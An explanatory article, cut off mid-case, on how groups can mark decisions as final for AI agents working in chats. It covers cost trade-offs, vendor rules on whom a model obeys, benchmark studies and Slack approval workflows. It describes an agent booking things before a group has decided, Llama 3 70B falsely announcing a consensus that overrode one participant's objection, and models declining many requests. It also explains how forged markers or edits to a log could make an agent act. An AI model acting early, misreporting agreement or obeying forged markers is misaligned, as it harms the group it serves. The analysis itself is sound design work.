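# How groups can mark a decision as final for AI agents

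## How an AI agent can tell that a group has decided

AI agents are language models that answer questions and also use software to carry out tasks. Many now work inside groups, where they read a team's chat, files or votes and can book, pay, send and publish on the team's behalf. Such an agent has to distinguish proposals from decisions in what people write. People often don't say which they mean, because colleagues who know one another can usually work it out. A closure marker is an explicit sign, readable by software, that a group has ended a discussion and reached a decision. It may be a line in a file, a command to a bot, a recorded vote or a statement by a named person.

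In an invented example, five colleagues at a small company are discussing in a chat channel whether to launch a product on 14 May or 21 May. After they discuss printers and venue prices, Marta writes "let's go with the 14th". Dev reacts with a thumbs-up emoji and Ruth with a party popper. Kofi stays silent. Forty minutes later, Owen asks whether the 21st would be safer for the printers. An AI agent receives every message in the channel and is allowed to reserve the venue and send the invitations.

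The same words and emoji could appear whether or not the group has decided. It may have decided, if Marta runs launches, two people agreed with her, Kofi has no stake in the date and Owen missed the message. But Marta might only have been suggesting an option, Dev's thumbs-up might have meant only that he had seen it, and Kofi might control the budget and be on a plane. To tell these cases apart, the agent needs to know how these people relate to one another, and it may have no record of that.

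### Early action and wrongful reopening

If the agent books the venue when Marta was only suggesting an option, it makes the error of early action, which is acting on a proposal before the group has adopted it. The company may lose its deposit. The booking also biases the discussion, because Kofi now has to argue against a date the company has already put a deposit on.

The opposite error is for the agent to treat a matter as open when the group has already decided it. The agent might answer Owen with a comparison of the two dates, or ask the whole channel to confirm. Reopening a decision means putting it back into question after it was settled. People often do this legitimately, for example when the printer goes bankrupt, but an agent makes an error if it reopens a decision without grounds that the group accepts.

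An agent can err by acting before a group has decided or by asking after it has. It can nearly always make fewer errors of one kind by making more of the other. Suppose it puts a probability p on the group having decided, undoing a premature booking takes 120 minutes of people's time, and a needless question takes 15 minutes, three for each of five people. Acting now wastes an expected (1 − p) × 120 minutes, and asking wastes an expected p × 15 minutes. Acting wastes less time only when p exceeds 120/135, or about 0.89. An agent that is 80% sure should therefore ask, but if its 80% is accurate, four out of five of those questions will go to people who have already decided. If it acts at 80% instead, one booking in five will be premature. To reduce both errors, the agent needs better evidence, and researchers have begun to measure how badly models do in group chats without it.

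Developers ease this trade-off by treating reversible steps differently from irreversible ones. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes suggested prompts telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working, but to check in before doing anything irreversible or destructive. In the launch thread, the agent might place a free hold on the venue for the 14th and tell the channel, but not pay the deposit. The guide also points to a tool that lets the model ask a question while it keeps working on anything that doesn't depend on the answer.

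This helps, but the invitations have to go out eventually, and asking has drawbacks too. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, which includes asking for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But it also lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks among the habits that make Claude annoying and less useful.

### Five questions that define a marker

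An agent can learn little from a tick or the word "decided" until the group has agreed on what it means. The group can settle most of that by answering five questions.

1. Who may set it? The closer is the person, or the rule, entitled to set the marker. For the launch it could be Marta alone, any three of the five, or a rule that a date stands if nobody objects by Friday noon. If anyone at all may set the marker, the agent learns only that somebody wanted the discussion to end.

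2. Exactly what text does it cover? "The 14th" leaves out the venue and the spending limit. A marker on the sentence "Launch on 14 May at the Corn Exchange, deposit up to €800" covers both, while a marker on the thread as a whole leaves the agent to compose the decision for itself. The group also needs a rule for what happens if someone edits the sentence afterwards.

3. When does it take effect? It may be at once, or after a period for objections. If Kofi lands at six, an hour's delay may be worthless and a day's delay may be enough.

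4. Where does the group record it? Chat is a poor place. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI notes that ChatGPT cuts down conversations too long for the model to process, favouring the newest and most relevant material. The user may not know which parts the model can still see. An agent that relies on the channel's history could lose a decision made in March by the time it sends invitations in May.

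5. How can the group reopen it? Somebody has to be able to, or the first mistake is permanent. But the agent needs to distinguish Owen wondering aloud about printers from Owen exercising a right to put the date back on the table.

With a single user, most of this can fit into one exchange. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the current Model Spec in which the model must propose precise limits before it books a business trip to London: a budget of at most $4,000 and twenty-four hours to finish. It must then stay within those limits even when exceeding them would serve the user's interests. The proposal gives the user an exact text to accept, and it has an expiry. The closer is obvious because only one person can accept. If the same proposal goes to Marta, Dev, Ruth, Kofi and Owen, the agent has to count thumbs-ups again.

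Groups that want a decision to last usually write it down in a decision record, which states what the group decided, by whom, when and usually why. A decision log collects these records in one place. Software teams often keep theirs beside the code, as architecture decision records. Each record can have a status field that shows whether the decision is proposed, accepted, rejected or superseded (replaced by a later decision on the same question). If Marta moves the launch to the 21st, she adds a new record and marks the old one "superseded", so that an agent that finds both can tell which is in force.

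### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish about several users

A developer's general rules may rank the people who instruct a model by role. Colleagues in a channel often share one role, and in that case the ranking doesn't help an agent tell whether the group has decided.

Anthropic uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to. It names three types: Anthropic, operators (the companies and individuals who build on its models) and users. A person's role in the conversation determines which type they are. Even if Marta owns the company, she is a user when she types into the channel, and by default Claude should treat her messages like those of a relatively trusted adult member of the public. Some people in a conversation may not be principals. If the printer joins the channel, Claude should be considerate towards them without following their instructions.

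Operators can change these defaults. They can restrict what users may alter, give users up to as much trust as the operator has, or extend trust on one matter only, for instance by telling Claude to believe what users say about their occupations. It seems to follow that the company could state in the agent's standing instructions, which outrank the chat, that only Marta settles launch dates.

OpenAI ranks instructions in what it calls the chain of command. In the 2025 version of the Model Spec, the levels run from root rules, which nobody can override, through system, developer and user instructions, to guidelines, which context alone can override. All user messages share one level, and when messages at the same level conflict, the later one supersedes the earlier. OpenAI issued the current version on 29 October 2026 and reorganised it around five values. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora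 tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI still sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users steer within what developers allow. The commentator thezvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged, with later commands still overriding earlier ones at the same level.

The rule that the latest message wins suits one person who changes their mind. It works badly for a group. If the company's software passes all five colleagues' messages to the model as user messages, and Owen writes "book the 21st" instead of asking about printers, his instruction displaces Marta's simply because it came later. Whoever types last becomes the closer. A developer can prevent this with a higher-ranking instruction that names Marta, much as an operator can with Claude, but somebody has to think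 of it. (OpenAI did try a product with several users in one conversation. OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT* describes that pilot as winding down, and since 9 July 2026 nobody has been able to create or join a new group chat.)

Two passages in the current Model Spec come closer to the situation in the launch thread. In one, a user has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a lava cake, the model should check first, but if the user says to order it despite the earlier rule, the model should go ahead. The user can therefore reopen the earlier decision, but has to acknowledge it first. thezvi objects that people should be able to bind themselves more tightly, at least enough to make reversing the decision considerably harder. The objection is stronger for groups, where the person lifting the rule may not be the one who made it.

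In the other passage, OpenAI wants the model to help users reflect, and warns it against treating a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision already made. The passage is about one person thinking something over, but an agent makes the same mistake on behalf of five people if it books the 14th before Kofi lands because it is sure he will agree.

An agent usually reads a group's decision log through a tool. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside documents and tool results as information, and OpenAI's 2025 text gives quoted material and tool outputs no authority unless a higher-level instruction delegates some to them. So the word "accepted" in a status field does not by itself instruct an agent to act. Someone with the authority to instruct the agent has to tell it beforehand to act on accepted records in that log, and after that anyone who can edit the log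 can cause the agent to act.

### When a marker pays

Marking decisions takes effort, and for many of them the effort is not worth it. A rough test compares costs and savings per decision, all in minutes of people's time. Let c be the effort of marking a decision, m the share of decisions that people forget to mark, and D the cost of the delay when an agent waits for a marker that never comes. Let e0 be the rate of wrong action without the marker, e1 the rate with it, and L the loss from one wrong action. The marker pays when

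c + mD < (e0 − e1)L

As an invented example, suppose the agent acts wrongly on one decision in ten without a marker (e0 = 0.10) and one in fifty with it (e1 = 0.02), and each wrong action wastes L = 120 minutes. The marker then saves 0.08 × 120 = 9.6 minutes per decision. If people forget to mark one decision in five (m = 0.2) and each lapse wastes D = 30 minutes, forgetting reduces that saving by 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes. The marker is therefore worthwhile if c, the time taken to mark a decision, is no more than 3.6 minutes. Marta can copy a sentence into a log in that time, but a vote that takes each of the five colleagues a minute uses 5 minutes in total, which is too long.

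With these figures, the loss from forgetting to mark decisions is greater than the most effort that marking can take and still be worthwhile. If people forgot 32% of the time, even a marker that took no effort would only break even. An agent could reduce D by asking Marta whether an apparent decision is ready to mark, but each prompt adds a little of the needless questioning that the marker was meant to prevent.

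The stakes matter too. At one minute of effort per decision, L has to exceed 87.5 minutes for the marker to be worthwhile, so it makes sense for a group to mark decisions about launch dates but not about lunch. The test probably undervalues markers slightly, because it counts the delay they cause but not the delay they prevent when a cautious agent would hesitate over an unmarked thread.

All of this assumes that e1 is low. Forged or gamed markers raise it, as when someone who is not the closer sets the marker, edits the text under it, or satisfies the rule without the agreement that the rule is meant to indicate. If e1 rises from 0.02 to 0.05, the saving falls to 6 minutes, and the loss from forgetting cancels all of it. L is also unlikely to stay at its average, because a forger chooses which decision to forge. One extra forged marker in a thousand decisions, at a loss of 3,600 minutes,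 adds an average loss of 3.6 minutes per decision, which is the entire margin in the example. An agent that trusts the marker may also no longer read the thread closely enough to notice that Kofi never agreed.

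## What AI assistants infer from group chats without a marker

Whether a marker is worth using depends largely on e0, the rate at which an agent acts wrongly when it has only the conversation to rely on. For the launch-date thread, we used an invented rate of 10%. Five recent studies give some idea of how models perform in real group chats, synthetic chats, simulated meetings and transcripts of design meetings. None measures e0 directly or compares marked with unmarked decisions, so they don't show how much a marker would help. They do document the mistakes that models make, and some count them.

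### A departure date that moved

*One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GroupAssistBench, a test built from 50 Chinese group chats (80,299 messages) in which people planned trips, took classes or ran projects with an AI assistant in the channel. Of its 2,395 items, 1,374 test what Hu and colleagues call recall, in which a model answers a question about the chat, such as which restaurant the group settled on. The other 1,021 test what they call use, in which the model carries out a request, such as drafting a plan or posting a reminder, and a good reply has to respect what the group said earlier. An agent that books things and sends messages needs both, since it could give the right date when asked and still put the wrong one on the invitations.

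One of the groups, with nine members, was planning a trip. On 15 April a member suggested meeting at 7:30 am on 1 May, and another added a rule that anyone who didn't show up would pay the group ¥500. The next day a third member asked about leaving on 30 April instead, for about ¥50 more each, to avoid the 1 May rush. By message 448 the group had approved the change.

Hu and colleagues made two items from this thread. The first stops at message 104, where a member asks the assistant to remind the no-shows to pay on departure day. At that point, departure day is still 1 May. The second stops at message 452, where a member asks for a reminder about tickets and travel costs. By then, a reply loses points for giving 1 May as the departure date, and gains points for counting all nine travellers and mentioning that one of them wants a window seat.

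The member who suggested 1 May wrote "Let's meet", which is as ambiguous as Marta's "let's go with the 14th". A reader can tell that the group has adopted the date only when other members start making rules that assume it.

A grading model marks each reply against a list of points specific to the request. In another item, a group cut its planned anniversary video from a five-minute retrospective to a three-minute montage. A reply that states the final version earns three of the ten available points. One that treats the five-minute plan as current can miss those three points and lose two more, a difference of half the available score.

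OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra received the full chat up to each request. It scored 0.505 on requests that depended on one earlier fact and 0.303 on requests where earlier facts conflicted, for instance because the group had changed its mind. The other three models that received the full chats also did worse when facts conflicted, scoring no higher than 0.374 on those requests.

Conflict accounts for only part of the fall, because these requests also require the model to combine several facts. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.435 when it had to combine facts that did not conflict. The remaining gap of 0.13 is a better estimate of how much a changed decision lowers the score. The prompt told the models to consider explicit corrections and decision authority, and not to treat a superseded value as current, but they had to work out from the conversation which values had been superseded.

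The absolute scores are probably too low. When three people graded 180 replies by hand, their scores averaged 0.13 higher than the grading model's, and they upheld only about half of its penalties. Every request with a conflict carries a penalty for using the old value, so harsh grading may also exaggerate the fall in scores.

Users notice these mistakes. To decide what to penalise, Hu and colleagues collected 97 messages in which members of five groups corrected the assistant about themselves or their group. Twelve corrected an outdated value, such as a subject that had changed from biology to geography. Another 17 concerned an earlier statement or a settled plan.

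### Remembering a decision without applying it

Rereading a year of messages for every request would be slow and expensive, so developers often give an agent a memory system, which stores notes on the conversation and retrieves a few when needed. In GroupAssistBench, all the memory systems passed their notes to GPT-5.6 Terra. EverMemOS had the highest recall score of these systems, 0.621, compared with 0.570 when the model read the full chat. On use, EverMemOS scored only 0.247, compared with 0.431 for the model with the full chat.

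Some of that shortfall comes from requests the model declined to answer. In a sample of 60 requests, the model working from EverMemOS declined 25. Declining keeps an agent from booking the wrong venue, but it doesn't help the group much.

Hu and colleagues traced 497 facts that appeared both in a recall question and in a request from the same group. When a model with a memory system left one of these facts out of its reply to the request, the system had failed to retrieve it in 36% of cases. In the other 64%, the model had the fact but didn't use it, though strict grading inflates this figure somewhat. Models also used the facts they had less often when the request came from a real member than when Hu and colleagues had generated it for the test (58% against 71% for models reading the full chat). The generated requests asked about the matter that the fact bore on, whereas a real member might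 ask about tickets and leave the assistant to realise that the date matters.

Even with a decision log, an agent could find the record of the new departure date, with its status set correctly, and still ignore it when writing the reminder.

*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on 120,000 messages that GPT-5 wrote as chats between simulated colleagues in technology, finance, healthcare and manufacturing. The researchers made some of the simulated teams reverse decisions partway through. Hindsight, the system with the best overall accuracy, answered 46.0% of all questions correctly, but only 17.8% of those about changed decisions, such as a rescheduled deadline. HippoRAG did best on those questions, with 27.1%, and plain keyword search scored 25.2%.

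Among the purpose-built memory systems, Mem0 and Hindsight seem to have failed on changed decisions for different reasons. Mem0 had the lowest score, 4.7%, and stored new statements alongside the obsolete ones. Hindsight tied with MemGPT for the next lowest, 17.8%, though Yang and colleagues don't comment on MemGPT. Hindsight combines notes from several messages, which they think helps it connect scattered evidence but also makes old decisions harder to replace.

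These percentages are not error rates for ordinary use, because Yang and colleagues kept only questions that a baseline system had failed to answer. A small, older model, GPT-4o-mini, built the memories. The chats are also synthetic, and the technology set has 20,788 decision points in 30,000 messages, far more than one would expect from a real team.

The selection of questions may also explain why the two studies seem to disagree. In GroupMemBench, most failures were in retrieval. Depending on the system, the model never received the right message on 41% to 79% of the questions, and received it but still answered wrongly on 7% to 24%. Hu and colleagues instead found more facts lost after retrieval than before it. If a question was kept because a retrieval-based baseline failed on it, retrieval is likely to be difficult for that question. The tasks also differ, since GroupMemBench consists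 of questions, while in GroupAssistBench the gap between having a fact and applying it appeared in requests for help.

### Tentative talk recorded as a decision

Both benchmarks mainly test whether a model keeps up with a group that has decided, and much less whether it acts before the group has decided. GroupAssistBench also deliberately leaves out many doubtful cases. Hu and colleagues included a disagreement between members only if the conversation later resolved it. They accepted 338 of 595 possible changes of plan, normally only when three separate model votes agreed that the new value replaced the old one.

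Three people checked 120 of the finished items and rejected five by majority, two of them because the model that extracted the facts had read too much into a tentative message. That rate is low, but the items had already been heavily filtered.

*GADR* (da Silva and Gama, 2026) describes a tool that turns transcripts of spoken meetings into draft architecture decision records. The tool uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lists the decisions it finds, then criticises and revises the list. It then looks up technical background and writes a record for each decision. Da Silva and Gama tried the tool on five meetings, four held by student teams and one by senior researchers. Experienced software architects listed 23 decisions in the transcripts, and the tool's 17 records covered about 18 of them.

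The coverage figure of 18 out of 23 measures only what the tool missed. The tool also recorded decisions that nobody had made. It recorded one student team's tentative talk about how to structure their game as an accepted decision. It listed Lambda, a cloud service, as an option that another team had rejected, though that team had not yet decided. A member of a third team pointed out that a Python script had only been a possibility. Da Silva and Gama give these as examples and don't count all such cases. If each affected one record, at least three of the 17 records (18%) were wrong, so the invented 10% for the launch thread is not obviously too high.

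The tool's design may partly explain this. When it reviews its own list, it checks for overlaps, omissions, duplicates, trivial items and decisions too small to deserve a record, but not for whether the team actually decided. Its working entry for each decision also has no status field. da Silva and Gama recommend that future versions show the status so that people can correct it. Participants were fairly happy with the drafts and agreed with the extracted decision in 52 of 55 ratings. But they were rating their own projects, and might have accepted a firm record of a loose discussion as a fair account of where they ended up.

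The tool's records matched the architects' lists best where the team had stated the decision explicitly. This is consistent with explicit statements helping, but it comes from only five meetings. Teams may state their most important decisions most clearly and also return to them most often, and either habit would make those decisions easier to find.

### Detecting agreement automatically

An alternative is to have a second model watch the discussion and announce when people agree. *Finding Common Ground* (Heller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six models that are now old, including ChatGPT 4 and Llama 3 70B. The first test was stance detection, in which a model classifies whether the writer of a short text is for or against something. Llama 3 70B was the most accurate model on both datasets, scoring 93.4% on claims taken from Wikipedia but only 66.7% on posts from online debates.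 The debate posts included just two neutral examples, so they offer almost no evidence on whether models recognise people who haven't made up their minds, who may be the people who matter most in a group chat.

Heller and colleagues then simulated a conference on drug policy. Two models debated, a third moderated, and a judge model decided after each round whether the debaters agreed or should continue. ChatGPT 4 graded five of each judge's decisions, partly on whether the judge had used the right format. It gave itself 10 out of 10 on all five. Llama 3 70B and the much smaller Gemma 2 9B averaged 9.6, while Mixtral 8x7B averaged 2. The high scores are weak evidence, because there were so few decisions, no human participants and a grader that also graded itself. The low scores are more informative, since they show that ChatGPT 4 still rated some models poorly as judges even though they can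 classify stances fairly well.

Heller and colleagues also ran the simulation without a judge, and the moderator moved on before the debaters had covered one of the seven groups of criteria that a real conference had identified. When they added a judge, it sent the debaters back for more discussion after the first round. A judge can therefore slow down a hasty moderator, although the comparison covered only one topic.

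Even with a perfect agreement detector, an agent could misjudge whether a group has made a decision. All five colleagues in the launch thread could like the 14th but still be waiting for a budget check, in which case an agent relying on the detector would treat the date as final too early. Or Marta could be entitled to choose the date and do so although two people disagreed, and the agent would wrongly treat it as undecided.

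### A consensus that one participant had rejected

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 26 models on Muses-Bench, a set of three tests. In one of them, the model has to find a meeting time for a group. Its instructions tell it to detect when the group has reached consensus and then finalise the time, so the model effectively decides when the discussion is over. A run succeeds if the final time suits everyone whose attendance is mandatory.

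The best scheduler, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1% of cases, compared with 69.4% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 did better when participants gave their availability at the start (85.2%) than when it had to ask for some of it (75.0%). Across models, success rates fell as groups grew. A language model simulated the participants. When Yang and colleagues used a weaker model for this, the success rates of three of the schedulers fell by between 3 and 28 points, so the exact percentages depend a good deal on the simulation.

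In one transcript, Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, was arranging a meeting for six people and asked about Wednesday at 10:30. Four accepted. Oliver said he could manage 11:00 or 13:00. Rupert said critical system maintenance made 10:30 impossible and he could do only 11:00 or 14:00. The model wrongly announced a consensus on 10:30, assured Rupert that the time worked for him too, and listed all six as attending. It could have asked the others about 11:00, which Oliver and Rupert had both offered.

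Llama 3 70B succeeded in only 22.9% of cases, and stronger models presumably make this mistake less often. But the mistake would be hard to catch, because anyone who read only the final output would see a time and a full list of attendees, with no sign of Rupert's objection. If a group lets an agent set its closure markers, members like Rupert need a way to contest them.

Another Muses-Bench test gives each user a numerical authority level and tells the model to follow the higher-ranking person when instructions conflict. Yang and colleagues measured how well models followed the instructions, using constraints that software can check, such as a word limit. Nearly all the models did worse when users' instructions conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86% to 62%.

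In a separate exercise, models only had to choose which requests to accept. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.9 on a measure that penalises both accepting the wrong requests and refusing the right ones. So the strongest models nearly always pick the right person to follow when the prompt states everyone's rank, but a real channel seldom provides ranks.

### A written policy, an external gate and a single organiser

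Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the losses from conflict. In one treatment, they gave the model a written policy with a verified list of users, their roles and authority, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. In another, a gate removed every request except those from the highest-ranking users before the model saw them. The gate always identified the highest-ranking users correctly, which a real one might not. The table shows the percentage of instructions' constraints that models satisfied before and after each change, and the difference with its 95% interval.

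| Model | Written policy | External gate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.7 → 68.0 (−5.8; −9.7 to −1.8) | no result |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.9 → 81.4 (+3.4; −0.8 to +7.6) | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.5 → 45.5 (−4.0; −9.0 to +1.2) | 49.5 → 64.8 (+15.3; +10.7 to +19.9) |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.2 → 67.5 (+7.3; +2.1 to +12.5) | 60.3 → 55.2 (−5.2; −11.1 to +0.7) |

The written policy clearly helped one model and hurt another. For the other two, the interval includes zero. The gate helped GPT-4o-mini a lot but may have hurt Qwen3-30B. Yang and colleagues suggest that the deleted requests sometimes contained context the model needed.

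The standard prompt already told models to follow the higher authority, so the experiment measured only the effect of explaining this at greater length. It also scored how well models executed instructions, which is different from whether they wait for a decision. The results therefore don't show that written rules about closers are ineffective, but a company that adds "only Marta settles launch dates" to its agent's instructions should still test whether the agent's behaviour improves.

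It should test this especially if Marta is junior. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior job title and told the models that authority depended on who owned the task. Three of the four models did about as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower, apparently because it still gave some weight to seniority.

Having one organiser answer for everybody produced a larger and more consistent gain. When Yang and colleagues reran the meeting test this way, with the same participants and calendars, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for all four models they tried. GPT-5.2 went from 63.0% to 94.4% when it had everyone's availability from the start.

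This is the best support in any of the five studies for having a named closer, but it is indirect. With a single organiser, the model doesn't have to judge whether six people agree or keep track of all their messages, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects. The organiser also already knew everyone's calendar. In a real company someone would have to collect that information, so some of the agent's work would shift to the organiser.

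### What a direct comparison would need

GroupMemBench is one of two studies that came close to testing a marker. To keep their synthetic chats coherent, Yang and colleagues had a model maintain a short ledger for each phase of a project, listing what the team had decided, which questions were open and which commitments were pending. The model rewrote the ledger every eight messages and had to move an open question to the decided list whenever someone answered it. The ledger is a small decision log, but they used it to generate the messages and didn't give it to the memory systems under test. Giving it to half of those systems would have shown whether the log improved on the 27.1% result.

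Hu and colleagues tried something like a status label. For each retrieved fact, a model noted whom it concerned, its scope, its status and whether it applied to the request, with a quotation that software checked against the chat. GPT-5.6 Terra then received these notes along with the facts. On requests with conflicting facts, the score rose from 0.253 to 0.276 with EverMemOS, and by similar or smaller amounts with the two other memory systems tested. But a model inferred each status from the same conversation, so the status could be wrong in the same ways as the final reply. A marker set by the group would add information that the conversation may not contain.

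Other researchers have tested whether models heed an explicit label marking which record is current. A direct test for group chats would be to give an agent the same threads with and without a marker, and count separately how often it acts too early and how often it wrongly reopens a decision. The threads would have to include some in which the group had not decided. Real threads like these are difficult to grade, because an outside reader may be no better than the agent at telling whether a member was suggesting or deciding. The experimenters would probably have to ask the members soon after the conversation, and some groups might find that they disagreed about whether they had decided.

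## Emoji reactions and approval steps in Slack

An emoji is probably the way to mark a decision as final that takes the least effort. In Slack, a workplace chat service, anyone reading a message can add one in a few seconds, and software can respond to it. If Marta's company agreed that a chequered flag means "adopted", she could settle the launch date about as quickly as Dev added his thumbs-up. But an agent can learn from Slack only which account put which emoji on which message, and when, so the group has to define what the reaction means.

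### Starting a workflow with an emoji

A Slack workflow is a series of automated steps. Slack's *Build a workflow* explains how to make one without programming, though it requires a paid plan. For the launch date, Marta would set it up like this:

1. She chooses "When an emoji reaction is used" as the starting event, and specifies the chequered flag and the launch channel.
2. She adds the steps she wants, such as posting a reply in the thread and adding an item to a list.
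3. She publishes the workflow. From then on, Slack runs the steps in order whenever someone adds a flag to a message in that channel.

A developer can also write an app, such as an AI agent, that receives reactions directly. Slack's *reaction_added event* includes the account that reacted, the name of the emoji, the account that wrote the message, the channel, the message's timestamp and the time of the reaction. It doesn't include the message's text, so the agent has to look that up.

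Someone may edit a message after it has been approved but before an agent reads it. Suppose Owen posts "Launch on 14 May at the Corn Exchange, deposit up to €800", Marta approves it with a flag emoji, and Owen then changes the amount to €1,800. An agent that looks up the message later sees the new amount with Marta's flag still attached. According to Slack's *message event*, an edited message carries the editor's account and the time of the edit, but the original text is no longer available. The agent can tell that the text changed after Marta flagged it, but not what she approved, unless it saved a copy. Slack can also notify an app of each edit. A careful agent would save the text as soon as the flag appears, and treat any later edit as cancelling the approval until Marta adds the flag again.

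When an agent looks up a Slack message, the total for each emoji is reliable, but the list of accounts that reacted may be incomplete. Slack's example shows 1,034 facepalms but lists only five of the accounts. This shouldn't matter much for five colleagues, but in a large channel, an agent checking whether particular people have agreed should record each reaction as it arrives. It should also track removed reactions, because Marta may take back her flag.

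The event data identify the account that reacted but don't show whether that person was entitled to decide. In the no-code version, Marta specifies an emoji and a channel, and anyone in the channel can then start the workflow. Slack's *Creating event triggers* includes code that responds to a single emoji in chosen channels, and a developer could presumably add a condition that the reaction must come from Marta's account. That would also exclude reactions added by other software, since Slack workflows can add reactions to messages.

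### Writing the decision into a log

A flag reaction in a busy channel is hard to find three months later, so it makes sense for the reaction to create an entry in a decision log. Idea Kitchen's *AI Recipe*, a newsletter tutorial, shows how to set this up in about 20 minutes with an agent from Zapier, a company that connects web services. When someone adds a chequered flag to a message, the agent retrieves the whole thread, summarises it and adds an entry to a database in Notion, a document tool. Each entry lists the date, the decision, the details, the options considered, the reasons and an owner. In the tutorial's example, a team decides to let new users skip a step at which a third of them were dropping out, and the entry lists Priya, a product manager, as the owner.

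The weakness is that a language model writes up the decision. The flag removes one source of error by showing that the group decided something, but the model still has to work out what the group decided. If the thread contains three dates and two venues, the model can record the wrong pair with no sign of doubt, under a real person's flag. The tutorial suggests first testing the agent on an old thread to see how well it identifies the decision, and warns that results may vary between runs.

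A safer design would have the agent copy the flagged message word for word into the "decision" field and write only the background in its own words. People would then have to flag a message that states the whole decision, so someone may need to write one first. The agent could also post the finished entry in the thread, where Kofi would see it when he lands.

The tutorial doesn't list a field for the person who added the flag. That person may not be the owner, so a separate field would let a reader check later whether the right person closed the discussion. A team can also build a simpler log inside Slack. Slack's *Rebuilding legacy workflows in the new version of Workflow Builder* lists steps that add an item to a list or update a canvas (a shared document). The workflow's own activity log is a poor substitute because Slack doesn't let users export it.

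### Sending an approval button to a named person

A button is less ambiguous than an emoji because it comes with a question and a label. Slack's *Custom Steps for Workflow Builder (existing app)*, a tutorial for developers, uses a request for time off as its example:

1. An employee starts a workflow from a link. The workflow gives the app two account IDs, one for the employee and one for the manager.
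2. The app sends the manager a message with two buttons, Approve and Deny.
3. The manager clicks one, and Slack sends the app a record of the click.
4. The app updates the message to show the result, then passes on the two account IDs and the decision to the next step of the workflow.

Slack's *block_actions payload* describes the record of a click. The record shows which account clicked which button, in which message and channel, and when. Because the app wrote the message, a colleague normally can't change the text after the manager has approved it.

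The sample code takes the manager's ID from the original request, not from the click. That works while the buttons are in a message that only the manager can see. If a team reused the code to put the buttons in a channel, anyone there could click Approve, and the output would still name the manager as the approver.

The code also doesn't check who the employee's manager is. In another tutorial, Slack's *Request time off app*, the employee chooses the manager in the same form where they enter the dates. The first tutorial has developers test the app by naming themselves as manager and approving their own request. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but a company would need to take the approver from a list that the requester can't edit.

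Buttons in the no-code workflow builder have better controls. A workflow pauses at a button until someone clicks it. Whoever builds the workflow can restrict the button to certain people, disable it after one click and set an expiry date. Marta's company could let anyone flag a proposal with the emoji, which would make the workflow post the proposal with a button that only Marta can click. The workflow would add the log entry after she clicks. This adds a click for Marta, but Slack checks that the click came from her account. Whoever manages the workflow can still change the restriction, so the company should limit who has that permission.

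Neither method defines what it means when nobody responds. If nobody clicks, the workflow stays paused. Zapier leaves an unanswered Slack approval request pending until someone approves it or it expires. Waiting is a sensible default for a deposit, but it doesn't suit a group that lets a date stand if nobody objects by Friday noon. That group's workflow needs to include the deadline and a way for Kofi to stop it.

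### Several people instructing one agent

By late 2026, several people in a Slack channel could direct the same agent. In August, Slack launched a feature that lets an agent open a dedicated channel for a long task and carry over the context of the original conversation. The feature works with Anthropic's Claude, Cognition's Devin, GitHub's Copilot and Vercel's agent, with ChatGPT to follow (Hernandez, *Slack Code*, 2026).

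Hernandez, who works at Slack, calls this "multiplayer" work. In her example, an agent has built a prototype. A designer suggests a change, an engineer inspects the code and a product manager adds something a customer said. The agent incorporates the feedback and continues. She doesn't discuss what the agent should do if the feedback conflicts, such as when the designer wants a larger button and the product manager wants it removed. She says people without access to the development tools can comment and help guide decisions, while the agent and authorised colleagues handle actions that require additional credentials. But a colleague with the credentials to publish the prototype may not have the authority to choose its design.

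Slack's *Governance and trust*, a guide for agent developers, recommends logging who triggered each request, asking for approval before the agent creates, sends or deletes anything, and requiring confirmation for high-impact actions. It also suggests offering "Always allow", "Allow once" and "Deny", and no longer asking about a type of action once "the user" has chosen "Always allow". The guide gives no rule for whose approval counts when several people are present, so in a shared channel the developer has to decide whether Dev's "Always allow" also covers an action that Owen requests.

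Slack's *Developing an agent* suggests using thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to collect feedback on an agent's answers, so a thumbs-up could also be a rating. If the agent posts "So the launch is on 14 May?" and Dev adds a thumbs-up, he might be approving the date, confirming the summary or rating the answer. Software that collects ratings would record his reaction as a rating, whichever he meant.

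In Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge*, Slack's chief product officer, Jaime DeLanghe, describes a channel where Slack's staff use an emoji reaction to add an item to a list, and an agent picks up the task. This is fine for drafting a briefing, where a mistaken reaction wastes little work. DeLanghe also advises teams to work in public channels, because agents can't see decisions made in private messages. In Slack's tutorial, the manager clicks the approval button in private, so the workflow should post the result in the channel or the log, where agents can see it.

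### A thumbs-up that cost a farmer $82,200

In *South West Terminal Ltd. v Achter Land & Cattle Ltd* (2023), the King's Bench for Saskatchewan, a Canadian court, had to decide what a thumbs-up meant. On 26 March 2021 Kent Mickleborough, a buyer for a grain company, texted farmers an offer of $17 a bushel for flax to be delivered that autumn. He spoke to one of them, Chris Achter, by phone, then drew up and signed a contract for 87 tonnes. He texted Achter a photograph of the front page with the words "Please confirm flax contract". Achter replied with only a thumbs-up emoji.

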